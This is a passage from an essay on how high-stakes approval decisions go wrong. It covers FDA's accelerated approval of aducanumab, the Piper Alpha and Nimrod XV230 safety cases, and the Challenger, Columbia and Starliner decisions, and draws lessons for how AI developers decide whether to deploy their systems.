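FDA was due to decide by 7 March 2021 but extended the deadline to 7 June. On 7 April an internal council of experts also responded unfavourably to ordinary approval. FDA then turned to *accelerated approval*, a route for drugs that treat serious diseases and may offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatments. This route lets a company rely on a *surrogate endpoint*, such as a laboratory measurement or a scan, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit, and FDA can withdraw the drug if that trial fails.

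For aducanumab, the surrogate was a reduction of amyloid in the brain, and every trial that measured it had found a large one. Biogen still carried the burden of proof, but accelerated approval let it meet that burden with the surrogate instead of direct evidence of clinical benefit. BioPharma-Reporter's *Insights into FDA's decision to approve Biogen's Aduhelm* (2021) reports that Peter Stein, who directed FDA's office of new drugs, agreed that the evidence was too weak for ordinary approval but supported the accelerated route.

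Senior FDA officials met on 26 April. Most favoured approving aducanumab on a substitute measure and one abstained, according to Advisory Board (2021). The director of the statistics office said the evidence was insufficient for any kind of approval. Two days after the meeting, the FDA told Biogen about the new route, and on 7 June it approved the drug.

FDA had never asked the advisory committee about accelerated approval, and the council of experts didn't discuss it either. At the November meeting, Billy Dunn, who led the agency's neuroscience office, had said that FDA was not using amyloid as a surrogate. FDA had also written in its published 2018 guidance that there was "no sufficiently reliable evidence" that an effect on such markers would be reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Unlike researchers who switch outcomes in published trials without saying so, FDA disclosed the change,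 but only when it announced its decision.

### The case for approving it

FDA had serious reasons for the approval. Cavazzoni, who directed FDA's drug centre, points out in *FDA's Decision to Approve New Treatment for Alzheimer's Disease* that more than six million Americans had Alzheimer's and that no new type of drug for it had reached the market since 2003. She argues that accelerated approval exists for cases like this one, where a benefit is likely but uncertain. FDA also told the House committees that it had new data from trials of two similar drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, some of which had not been available in November.

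Patients had a strong argument against waiting. EMERGE and ENGAGE took nearly three years to recruit participants and were meant to treat each for 18 months, so a new trial on the same schedule would have taken more than four years. People with Alzheimer's live four to eight years after diagnosis on average. Many who were in the early stages in 2021 would have died or become too ill for the drug before the result came. People with the disease told the advisory committee how it had affected their families, and Alzheimer's Research UK called for new treatments "without delay" in a statement quoted by Science Media Centre.

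This argument depends on the drug working. In Pharmacy Times' *FDA Approves First New Alzheimer's Drug in Nearly 2 Decades*, the head of the Alzheimer's Association called aducanumab the first approved drug to delay decline, but the confirmatory trial still had to establish that it did. The drug also caused brain swelling in about 35 percent of people on the high dose. Roughly a quarter of those people had symptoms, which were rarely severe.

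Later trials suggest that amyloid was a more reasonable choice than it had seemed, but not a dependable one. Heidebrink and Paulson report that lecanemab slowed decline by 27 percent in a large trial and won full approval in July 2023. Trials of another antibody, gantenerumab, failed even though it removed about as much amyloid. FDA already knew in 2021 that ENGAGE had shown the same pattern.

### Which parts held

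The advisers stayed independent even though the briefing document was slanted. But FDA's notice of the meeting (2020) describes the committee's role as giving advice and recommendations, so it could not block the approval. Three members resigned within weeks of the approval. One of them, the Harvard professor Aaron Kesselheim, called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history".

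FDA's statisticians also held to their view, but they had no veto either. FDA published the memos recording their dissent only after it had approved the drug.

FDA also approved the drug for Alzheimer's disease in general, although the trials had enrolled only people with early disease. Some Biogen staff had worried that a broad approval would hurt the company's credibility. FDA narrowed the approval a month later at Biogen's request, after doctors had objected.

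The most effective check came from outside the approval procedure. Hospitals such as the Cleveland Clinic declined to offer the drug, and in April 2022 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, restricted coverage to patients in approved studies. Biogen had expected Medicare to cover more than 85 percent of its patients. It had already halved the price from $56,000 a year, and had earned only $3 million from the drug in 2021. In May 2022 it dismantled most of its sales operation. Medicare could restrict coverage because it didn't have to follow the FDA's decision. An AI company's graduation decision has no such outside check when the company is the customer, as when it uses a model for internal research.

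The House committees published their report on 29 December 2022. The same month, Congress tightened the rules for accelerated approval in some ways, as BioPharma Dive notes. FDA can now require a drug's confirmatory trial to be under way before approving the drug. FDA had given Biogen until August 2029 to finish the confirmatory trial for aducanumab. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the trial, so the trial will never show whether aducanumab helps patients.

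### Fixing the routes as well

A second route to approval gives a developer another chance to pass, often on an easier test. Suppose an unsafe AI system has a 10 percent chance of passing the ordinary route and a 30 percent chance of passing one that accepts a substitute measure. If its developer can try the substitute after failing the ordinary route, and the two results are independent, the system has a 37 percent chance of approval (1 − 0.9 × 0.7).

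At the booking company, the team might fail to show that its agent causes no more outages than the engineers do. It could then argue that the agent's unusually tidy code should mean fewer outages, and offer to count outages once the agent is deploying alone. The burden of proof, the decider and the default would all stay the same, but the agent would be allowed to deploy alone based on evidence that nobody had agreed to accept.

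So a procedure that leaves the metric open has to fix the routes to approval in advance. It should list the routes, when each is available, what a substitute measure has to predict, and how strong the evidence for that link must be. Anyone who wants to change routes after a disappointing result should have to publish the reasons before the decision and put the new question to the same reviewers. The conditions for leaving a special protocol assessment would be a good test of those reasons, since they depend on what people have learned since the trial began. Under these rules, FDA could have cited the lecanemab and donanemab data as its reason, and its advisers could have said whether those data outweighed ENGAGE.

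This need not have delayed aducanumab much. FDA had announced the November meeting about 40 days ahead, and it approved the drug about 40 days after telling Biogen of the new route. The committee might still have voted no, and FDA might still have overruled it, but FDA would first have had to explain in public why its 2018 guidance no longer applied.

Where waiting causes harm, a company can still allow a provisional graduation based on a substitute measure. The graduation should cover only the uses that the evidence covers, and it should expire on a fixed date unless the confirming evidence has arrived. Aducanumab's approval had a deadline for the confirmatory trial but no expiry date, so the FDA would have had to act to take the drug off the market.

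## Safety cases after Piper Alpha and the loss of Nimrod XV230

British law requires offshore oil operators to write safety cases because they can't cause an explosion to test whether a platform would survive it, as a drug company can test its product on thousands of patients. AI developers have borrowed the method from industries like this one. The North Sea has had no repeat of the Piper Alpha disaster since the law changed. But the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire in the air eighteen months after its safety case was finished, and everyone aboard was killed.

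### From detailed rules to an argument

On 6 July 1988, an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil production platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. According to *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), the first was that the law should require operators to submit a safety case for each installation.

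According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, British safety law until 1974 consisted largely of specific, compulsory solutions, which officials wrote industry by industry after accidents. These rules couldn't keep up with new technology. The Health and Safety at Work Act of that year set goals instead. Nuclear sites had already needed safety cases since 1965. A company can satisfy a rule about the thickness of a fire wall without asking whether the wall is in the right place. Cullen wanted operators to ask such questions, and described the safety case as the way an operator "demonstrates to itself the safety of its activities".

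Parliament's new regulations took effect in 1993. From the end of November 1995, nobody could lawfully run an installation in British waters unless the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, had accepted its safety case. The operator must show that it has reduced the risk from major accidents as far as is reasonably practicable, which in British law means taking every precaution whose cost is not grossly out of proportion to its benefit. So the operator carries the burden of proof, and a regulator with no stake in the oil decides whether to accept the case. Under the regulations, the operator chooses the measurements.

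### One hazard, argued through

A safety case consists of claims, the evidence for them, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims. One hazard it can address is gas leaks during maintenance. Before anyone opens a pump, the crew has to isolate it by closing off the pipes that feed it. HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025) lists isolation failures among the main causes of offshore leaks. The Piper Alpha fire probably began when the night shift restarted a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance.

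| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gas rarely escapes during maintenance | Crews lock the valves shut, and nobody may restart a pump while a work permit is open | Permit audits, records of past leaks |
| A leak stays small | Detectors trigger shutdown valves, which cut off the gas | Test results for detectors and valves |
| People survive a fire that starts anyway | The living quarters keep out smoke until everyone can leave | Fire calculations, timed evacuation drills |

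People writing a safety case are most tempted to skip the middle column, which explains why the evidence matters. A shutdown valve may pass every test and still be useless if it sits where a fire would destroy it. An industry official quoted in the Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* said Piper Alpha had shown that a valve's precise location can be critical. Test results don't show whether a valve is badly placed, but an engineer who has to explain why those results matter may notice.

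The operator can also put numbers on the argument. Suppose crews isolate equipment 200 times a year and one isolation in 1,000 lets gas escape. If the shutdown valves fail to stop one leak in 20, and one in ten of those leaks ignites, the platform should have a serious fire about once in 1,000 years. If the leak records show that one isolation in 100 fails, the platform should have a fire about once in 100 years. The same is true if poor maintenance causes both the leaks and the valve failures, so that the valves fail in half of all leaks. The calculation therefore depends on the accuracy of the records and on the assumption that the safeguards fail independently.

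### Whether the regime reduced accidents

HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) was the first official attempt to measure the regulations' effect. HSE compared the risk in 13 safety cases before and after the operators' planned improvements. Expected deaths fell from 4 a year to 1.19, or about 70 percent. Three old platforms accounted for 82 percent of the reduction, and on the other ten installations expected deaths fell by only about half. These figures are all the operators' own predictions, and HSE acknowledged that some of the improvement probably had other causes.

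Companies began spending on safety well before the regulations existed. Offshore Technology's *Piper Alpha Disaster* puts the cost of upgrades immediately after the disaster at £1 billion, and operators did much of the work before they knew what Cullen would recommend. When researchers surveyed 21 companies for HSE, nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Ten of the other 12 mainly credited Cullen's report. Perhaps the shock and the inquiry would have achieved a good deal without the new law.

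A later study by Acheampong and colleagues at the University of Aberdeen used data on actual leaks. According to Energy Voice, it found that the regime reduced leaks by an average of 3.2 percent a year between 1995 and 2011, or about 40 percent in total, after allowing for the age and type of installation. But the regulations had already taken effect by 1995, so the data include no years before the regime for comparison, and its effect is hard to separate from that of steadily improving technology.

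The number of serious leaks fell unevenly. HSE counted 113 in 2001/02. Liability Risk and Insurance's *HSE figures on offshore oil and gas leaks* gives 61 for 2008/09, then 85 and 73 for the next two years. *Quarterly HCR Stats 2025 Quarter 4* (2026), from the industry trade body OEUK, gives provisional figures of 27 for 2024 and 19 for 2025, with no leaks in the worst category in either year. The North Sea also produces far less oil and gas than it did in 2001.

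After the Deepwater Horizon disaster in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, American officials looked to the British system. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. looks to British model to improve offshore drilling safety* (2010) reported that in 2008–09 about 27,000 British offshore workers had no deaths and 20 major injuries, while about 35,000 in the Gulf had four deaths and 285 injuries of all kinds. The choice of year favoured Britain, as the magazine Hazards pointed out that the British major injury rate almost doubled the year after. Hazards also noted that the official figures left out 17 deaths in offshore-related travel.

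The absence of a second Piper Alpha is weak evidence that the safety case regime works. If disasters on that scale happened once every 25 years on average without the regime, there would still be a 29 percent chance of none in the 31 years since 1995. The regime probably made the North Sea safer, because it forced operators to look for hazards and let a regulator shut down those that didn't, but nobody knows by how much. In December 2025, HSE was still finding serious failings in how operators isolate equipment.

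### The aircraft that was "safe anyway"

The Nimrod was a reconnaissance aircraft that the Royal Air Force had flown since 1969. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 had just refuelled in the air over Afghanistan when it caught fire and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, run back along the fuselage and leaked into a bay containing a hot-air pipe. The crew couldn't reach the bay, which had no fire suppression system.

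The Ministry of Defence made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in 2002. The Nimrod's was prepared between April 2001 and March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the official inquiry, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the inquiry's report, concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of XV230.

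Three organisations were responsible for the safety case. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, identified and assessed the hazards. The MOD's Nimrod project team, the customer, then dealt with the remaining risks. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

BAE left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified". Hazard H73, a fire caused by the hot-air pipe, was both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE's managers gave the impression that the work was complete, and Haddon-Cave found in his executive summary that they deliberately did not disclose how much was unfinished.

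The MOD team had put a fairly junior person in charge of the project and did not read BAE's reports carefully. It accepted the work, then rated H73 "Tolerable" itself. QinetiQ sent someone poorly briefed to the crucial meeting and later signed off the work without reading any of the reports. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

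Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believe that will treat a safety case as paperwork. But the 30-year record did not cover the aircraft as it was in 2005. In about 1979, engineers had added an air-conditioning system that kept the pipe hot during flight, and in about 1989 they had added permanent equipment for refuelling in the air. The combination that probably destroyed XV230 was only about 16 years old when the safety case was finished, and the RAF had used the fleet much more heavily since the late 1990s. The booking company would make the same mistake if it cited years of safe code changes, all checked by an engineer, as evidence that its agent could work without that check.

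### Apologies and risk cases

BAE first responded that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. But the safety case was badly wrong however the fuel had reached the pipe. Haddon-Cave had called BAE "a company in denial" throughout his review. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, BAE accepted full responsibility for failing to follow its own procedures and apologised unreservedly. QinetiQ said it wanted time to digest the report and would seek to learn from it.

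He still wanted the MOD to keep safety cases, but he wanted them to be short and easy to understand, with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft playing a major part in writing them. Very few people at the Nimrod's home base had known that its safety case existed. He also recommended creating an independent airworthiness authority and renaming safety cases "risk cases", to remind writers that their job was to manage risks and not to assume safety.

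The MOD set up the authority but did not keep the name. The change of authority mattered more, although the new body still gets its powers from the defence secretary. In its manual, the Military Aviation Authority admits that safety cases are still too often just stores of evidence, with nothing connecting the evidence to the claim of safety.

Haddon-Cave also complained that auditors checked the process for producing a safety case but not whether the safety case was right. Cullen had heard the same complaint years earlier, when he investigated a rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. The annual outside check of Anthropic's policy covers only procedure, so it has the same limitation.

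### What AI developers have borrowed

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, value safety cases for their flexibility, because a developer can choose the tests and safeguards that suit each system and change them as the technology changes. They also think that writing out the reasoning helps developers and outsiders find mistakes in it. A reader can dispute the step from "the model failed these tests" to "the model can't help anyone build a weapon" only if someone has written that step down.

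In an illustration that Buhl and colleagues call only a sketch, a developer argues that its model has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. No amount of testing could show that directly, so nearly everything depends on the argument that a model without certain abilities can't cause such an event. Buhl and colleagues also say there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, though most practitioners think they do.

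In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but too little of the practice. Engineers start a safety case when they begin designing a system and keep revising it until the system is retired. AI researchers mostly write about a case that a developer assembles at the end to explain why tests found nothing alarming. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not because it passed its tests. They also found an AI template with the same problem as the shutdown valve, in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rested directly on evidence, with no argument in between.

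Critics are right that AI developers can't appeal to the safety record of other industries while leaving out the methods behind it. OpenAI's plan to require safety documentation before training continues would partly answer this objection. But engine designers know fairly well why a blade survives hitting a bird, whereas AI developers often can't tell which training decision produced a behaviour. For now, AI developers will have to depend more on tests. Records from development would still help, for instance by showing that the developer removed material on weapons from the training data.

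Feakins and colleagues report a more basic criticism from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases harm people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risks throughout development. The Nimrod safety case shows how Greenblatt could be right in practice, because everyone involved set out to document a conclusion they already believed.

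Haddon-Cave's main remedy, having insiders write the safety case, won't fix safety cases for AI. The Nimrod's safety case suffered because its writers didn't know how crews used the aircraft. AI developers already write their own safety cases and know their systems better than anyone, but they also want to release those systems.

### What a hostile reader would have found

Clymer and colleagues, whose 2024 paper introduced many AI researchers to safety cases, suggested that a decision-maker should also review a "risk case", a separate argument that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that the MOD considered risk cases and rejected them. But Haddon-Cave had used "risk case" as a better name for a safety case, so the MOD's experience provides little evidence about what Clymer and colleagues proposed. Their proposal is a form of *adversarial review*, in which the reviewer's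 task is to find flaws in the case for approval.

The Nimrod had an independent adviser, but nobody was assigned to argue that it might catch fire. Such a person could have started by asking where fuel and heat came close together. The errors listed by the Military Aviation Authority and in Haddon-Cave's summary suggest how much that person would have found.

| What was wrong | What would have exposed it |
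|---|---|
| Many hazards were open or unclassified | Reading BAE's reports |
| The case relied on a fire detection and suppression system that the bay didn't have | Looking inside the bay |
| The case described the pipe as in use only when engines started, but it was hot throughout flight | Asking a flight crew |
| The case relied on insulation that had gaps and was partly in poor condition | Inspecting the pipe |
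| The case put leaks from fuel couplings at one per million flying hours | Checking the maintenance records |
| Fuel that overflowed during refuelling could get back into the fuselage | Reports from earlier flights, read with the pipe in mind |
| The MOD team rated the hazard "Tolerable" | A second review after the handover |
| A connected hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod in November 2004 | Reopening the case after the incident |

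A reviewer would almost certainly have caught the first five, since each required only reading, looking or asking. The leak rate was absurdly low. The RAF recorded 30 coupling leaks a year in 1988. If the rate was meant to apply to a whole aircraft, that many leaks would have required about 3,400 Nimrods flying day and night.

A review was less certain to catch the overflow. Crews knew that fuel could escape during refuelling and re-enter the fuselage further back, but somebody had to connect this with the hot pipe. A reviewer looking for ways a fire could start had a fair chance of making that connection, while one checking that the forms were complete had almost none. The last two failures came after the handover meetings, so a single review at that point would have missed them.

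An AI system is harder to inspect than the Nimrod's bay. A reviewer would need to read the model's logs, rerun its tests and question the people who trained it, and the developer can refuse each of these requests. A reviewer who saw only the finished safety case could have found the Nimrod's open hazards, provided that BAE had not removed them from the summary, but could not have found that the fire suppression system was missing.

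Finding the errors might not have saved XV230 either. A reviewer in 2004 would have reported to the MOD team, which was part of an organisation under orders to cut its costs by a fifth in five years. The fleet had kept flying while the safety case was incomplete, and nothing in the handover required it to stop if hazards were unresolved. The MOD could have set a default less drastic than grounding the aircraft, such as banning air-to-air refuelling until every fire hazard near the fuel system was resolved. The team would then have needed evidence that the pipe was safe before it could call the risk tolerable.

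## The Space Shuttle and the power to stop a launch

The Nimrod's safety case did not require the aircraft to stay on the ground while hazards were unresolved. NASA had a stricter rule for the Space Shuttle, which could fly only after contractors and managers had certified in writing that every part was ready. But on the evening of 27 January 1986, the burden of proof moved to the engineers who wanted to delay the launch, even though nobody had changed a rule. The shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch the next morning, killing all seven people aboard.

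### The evening before Challenger

Each of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters was built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint. At ignition the pressure opened the joints slightly, and the rings had a fraction of a second to fill the gap before hot gas got through. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the rocket motors, knew that cold rubber was stiffer and slower to seal. On the coldest launch so far, in January 1985, the seals had been at 53°F (12°C), and gas had got past the first ring and turned the grease behind it jet black. The forecast for Challenger's launch was 26°F (−3°C).

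The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructed what followed. Thiokol's engineers presented their evidence to NASA by telephone, and Robert Lund, the company's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. He said the shuttle might have to wait until April under such a limit. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled. Somebody pointed out that gas had also leaked past a seal at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's seal experts, couldn't quantify his concern when NASA asked him to.

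Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague kept arguing against the launch, using sketches and photographs. A senior vice president then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend launching, and Thiokol told NASA that the temperature was a concern but the data were inconclusive. A NASA manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke.

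"We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," Lund testified. He said that Thiokol had always had to prove that it was ready, and that he should have noticed the switch. Boisjoly remembered a colleague saying that they had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. So the standard of proof had also risen to near certainty. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, remarked that the engineers could never have proved that the seals would fail, because five of them held even on the day of the launch.

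The engineers had better evidence than they realised. That evening, people compared temperatures only among the flights with damaged seals and saw no pattern. When the Rogers Commission added the undamaged flights, it found damage on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all 4 at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a 0.3 percent chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven damaged ones. This analysis might have persuaded NASA to wait, but it would not have proved the launch unsafe, since all 24 shuttles had come back. Under the usual burden of proof, the engineers wouldn't have needed the analysis, because nobody knew how the seals would behave at 26°F and that was enough reason to wait.

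A numeric threshold didn't stop the launch either. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, understood that the motor was supposed to be qualified only between 40 and 90°F. Mulloy replied that the lower limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald called this reading asinine, because that much propellant would cool by only a few degrees even after hours at 100 below zero. The launch met the limit as Mulloy read it, but the propellant's average temperature was a poor measure of how cold the seals were.

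### Growing damage as a normal condition

The Commission blamed bad communication and concluded that Thiokol's managers had given in to please a major customer. The launch director and the two most senior shuttle managers never heard about the engineers' objections. The launch director testified that he would not have launched if he had known.

Ten years after the accident, the sociologist Diane Vaughan published a different explanation in a book discussed in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. She argued that people mostly followed the rules, and that years of doing so had taught everyone to regard damaged seals as normal. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003), on the next shuttle disaster, adopts much of this explanation and describes the process. The design allowed for no damage to the seals. When damage appeared, engineers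 analysed it, concluded that the joint could tolerate it and approved the next flight. They then treated later damage as expected, and with each safe return they accepted somewhat worse damage.

The records support much of this. In April 1985, one ring lost 0.171 inches of rubber, more than twice the 0.070 inches that a recent analysis had given as the maximum. NASA attributed the loss to a faulty leak check and kept flying. After the cold launch of January 1985, Thiokol had written an 18-page analysis that highlighted temperature as a concern. By the time the analysis reached NASA's top review, it had been cut to a single chart that called the risk acceptable and didn't mention temperature.

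But not everyone followed the rules. After the damage of April 1985, Mulloy imposed a formal launch constraint, which required the problem to be addressed before each flight, and then waived it six times in a row. NASA's rules required him to report the constraint to the next level of management, which apparently never heard of it. Five days before the launch, an entry in NASA's tracking system recorded the problem as closed. Mulloy said this was a mistake. A Thiokol engineer had requested the closure while his colleagues were still looking for a fix, and he told the Commission he did it because he was asked to.

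Vaughan's account still better explains how the burden of proof reversed. Earlier reviews had declared the seals an acceptable risk, so flying had become the settled position, and Thiokol was asking NASA to change it. People usually expect whoever wants a change to justify it. If the booking company's agent had deployed code alone for 24 weeks without an outage, an engineer who wanted to suspend it before an unusually busy weekend would probably be asked to prove that it would fail. The burden of proof could shift this way without anyone breaking a rule or even noticing.

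### Columbia and the missing photographs

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the shuttle Columbia launched, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and made a hole in its left wing. Hot air entered through the hole when Columbia returned to the atmosphere on 1 February, and the shuttle broke up with seven astronauts aboard. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blames NASA's management practices as much as the foam.

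Foam had fallen off on many earlier flights, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. Engineers wanted photographs of the wing in orbit. Managers cancelled one request to the Defense Department and apologised for it, because it had not gone through proper channels. They asked the engineers assessing the damage to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for images but didn't tell them how. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared this with Challenger. In both cases, managers reversed the usual burden of proof and asked engineers to prove that it was "unsafe to fly".

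The demand was even less reasonable than in 1986, because the engineers needed the photographs to find out whether the wing was damaged. A default of no launch couldn't help either, since Columbia was already in orbit. A procedure therefore needs a second default for problems that appear after a graduation. For Columbia, that default could have been to take the photographs unless somebody showed that they were pointless. AI developers need a similar default for a model that starts behaving oddly after release. Withdrawing the model at once may be excessive, but failing to investigate is indefensible.

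NASA had tried to fix its safety system after Challenger by creating a headquarters safety office in 1986. The office had no direct authority over safety work across the agency, and safety staff at the space centres still got most of their money from the programmes they supervised. Government auditors warned about this in 1990, but in 2003 programmes were still "buying" safety services from the people who were supposed to check them. At the Johnson Space Center, one official advised the shuttle programme on safety and also ran the review meant to check that advice independently.

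Nobody thought to call safety staff before the Challenger launch in 1986. During Columbia's last flight, safety staff attended the relevant meetings, listened and agreed. The comparison suggests that adding safety staff to meetings achieves little if they depend on the people they are supposed to challenge.

The Board recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for schedule or cost. It would decide what counted as an anomaly, verify that each shuttle was ready to launch, and be the only body that could waive a technical standard. Mulloy could not have waived his own launch constraint under this scheme. Control over waivers mattered because the shuttle programme had granted them for 3,233 of the 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed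 in ten years.

### How a dissent travels upward

NASA put the new authority in the chief engineer's office. According to SpaceRef, a task group checked the reforms before shuttle flights resumed and was satisfied that they met the intent of the Board's management recommendations.

NASA now has three technical authorities, for engineering, safety and health, which report separately from the managers who run a mission. Under 2008 rules set out in NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, their decisions on their own requirements bind the mission's managers, who can accept a decision or appeal. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* explains that a dispute then goes one level up in both chains of command at once. If the two sides still disagree, the dispute can keep rising as far as the Administrator, who heads the agency.

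An ordinary engineer can start this process too. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* requires that the disagreement have a sound rationale, that the engineer think it important enough for higher management to decide, and that the engineer ask for it to be recorded and resolved. Disliking a decision but being able to accept it is not enough. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) adds that people should be able to raise a dissent without retribution or suppression.

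So an engineer can force a review, and a technical authority can block a flight that doesn't meet its requirements unless a higher official overrules it. The Administrator makes the final decision, and also answers for NASA's budget and schedule. This is weaker than an absolute veto, but it fixes the worst failure of 1986. Mulloy treated the O-rings as a matter to be decided at his own level, and when he spoke to the manager of the shuttle programme later that night, he didn't mention Thiokol's objections. Under the new process, Boisjoly could have sent his objection up himself.

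The independence has gaps. NASA's *Technical Authority Process* lets the project manager approve the appointment of some engineering authorities, and lets one person be both a project's engineering authority and its systems engineering manager. Funding was also less settled than the Board had wanted. In 2018, fifteen years after the Columbia accident, NASA decided to keep its existing model of independent funding, according to its *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018). According to its *Technical Authority BSA Implementation Plan Decision Memo* (2018), NASA still planned to work out the minimum core of posts that needed independent funding and to look for gaps.

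### Starliner's two decisions

A propulsion malfunction on Boeing's Starliner capsule tested this system in 2024. On 5 June, the capsule was carrying two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the International Space Station for a planned stay of eight to 14 days. According to the NASA account reproduced in NASA Watch's *Boeing Starliner* (2026), the agency reviewed the flight data, ran tests on the ground, and decided to bring the capsule back empty. It landed in September after 93 days, and the astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

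In 2024, NASA kept Wilmore and Williams off Starliner's return flight because it had serious doubts about the capsule. Starliner landed safely, so nobody could have proved beforehand that it would fail, but that doesn't make NASA's decision wrong. Under the reasoning of January 1986, which required proof of danger to stop a launch, the two astronauts would have been aboard. NASA was right in 2024 to require evidence that the flight was safe instead.

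However, this was a fairly easy test, because the astronauts were safe on the station and another company could fetch them. Waiting cost NASA money, embarrassed it, and kept the astronauts in space for nine months, but NASA could be careful without abandoning the mission.

The decision to launch Starliner was harder, and NASA handled it worse. NASA commissioned an investigation in February 2025, and the findings were published a year later. According to ARY News' *Boeing Starliner test flight labeled top-level mishap by NASA* (2026), the investigation blamed hardware failures, gaps in the capsule's qualification, leadership mistakes and a breakdown of culture, which together created risks that did not meet NASA's standards for carrying people. The capsule had already had problems on its uncrewed flights. Boeing built it, but NASA acknowledged that it "accepted it and launched two astronauts",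 in a statement quoted in Ex Terra's *Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation Released*.

NASA's inspector general reached similar conclusions in a separate audit. The audit blamed an overestimate of the readiness of Boeing's Starliner capsule, unrealistic schedules and weak oversight, and NASA had only limited access to test data, according to the Russian news report *В NASA связали проблемы корабля Boeing Starliner с просчётами в планировании* (Darth Sahara, 2026). A technical authority can't insist on a standard if the contractor holds the evidence. Outside assessors at AI companies have the same problem when the developer decides which records they may see.

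NASA also took 17 months after the landing to put the flight in its most serious class of mishap, alongside Challenger and Columbia, even though the capsule had briefly lost the ability to manoeuvre as it approached the station. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) reports that NASA made the classification on 19 February 2026. The Columbia board had wanted an independent authority to decide what counts as an anomaly because managers with a schedule to keep tend to choose the milder label.

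The default now seems to be holding. The next Starliner flight will carry no crew, and Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (2026) reports that astronauts won't fly in the capsule until 2028 because of further safety redesigns.

### Why Thiokol's veto failed

The essay proposing that four separate groups approve risky AI deployments claimed that this rule would have prevented the Challenger launch. This is doubtful, because Thiokol in effect already had a veto. Hardy was appalled by the company's recommendation against launching but said he would not recommend a launch over its objection, and Thiokol's booster manager had just told NASA that he couldn't recommend one. To stop the launch, the company only had to repeat its answer. It gave up the veto within about half an hour because NASA was a major customer, according to the Commission.

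Extra vetoes would have helped only if their holders didn't depend on NASA's shuttle managers for money. In an AI company, the board could fix the safety team's budget for several years at a time, so executives couldn't cut it after an unwelcome objection. Outside reviewers need similar protection, such as a contract that the developer can't end early because it dislikes a finding.

Protecting the people who object is harder. Thiokol engineers later testified that management's authority had intimidated them. The engineers assessing Columbia's damage stayed silent when the manager running the meeting asked for comments, because they lacked numbers and she had already made her view clear. A written ban on retaliation helps, but the Starliner investigation still found communication breakdowns and unprofessional conduct during the mission, according to Republic World's *'Technical Difficulties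 Apparent'* (2026). NASA's training material claims that dissenting opinions have led to improvements in numerous cases, but *Stifling Dissent*, by the watchdog group POGO, finds few public success stories across US agencies generally. NASA could help settle the question by publishing how many formal dissents it receives and how each one ended.

A written default can make objecting less frightening. On the night before the Challenger launch, NASA asked whether anyone disagreed, so silence counted as consent. Boisjoly testified that nobody polled him. If the rules had prohibited a launch unless each responsible engineer approved it by name, he could have stopped the countdown by saying nothing. The rules would also have had to stop managers from replacing an engineer who withheld approval, because otherwise managers could have found someone else to sign.
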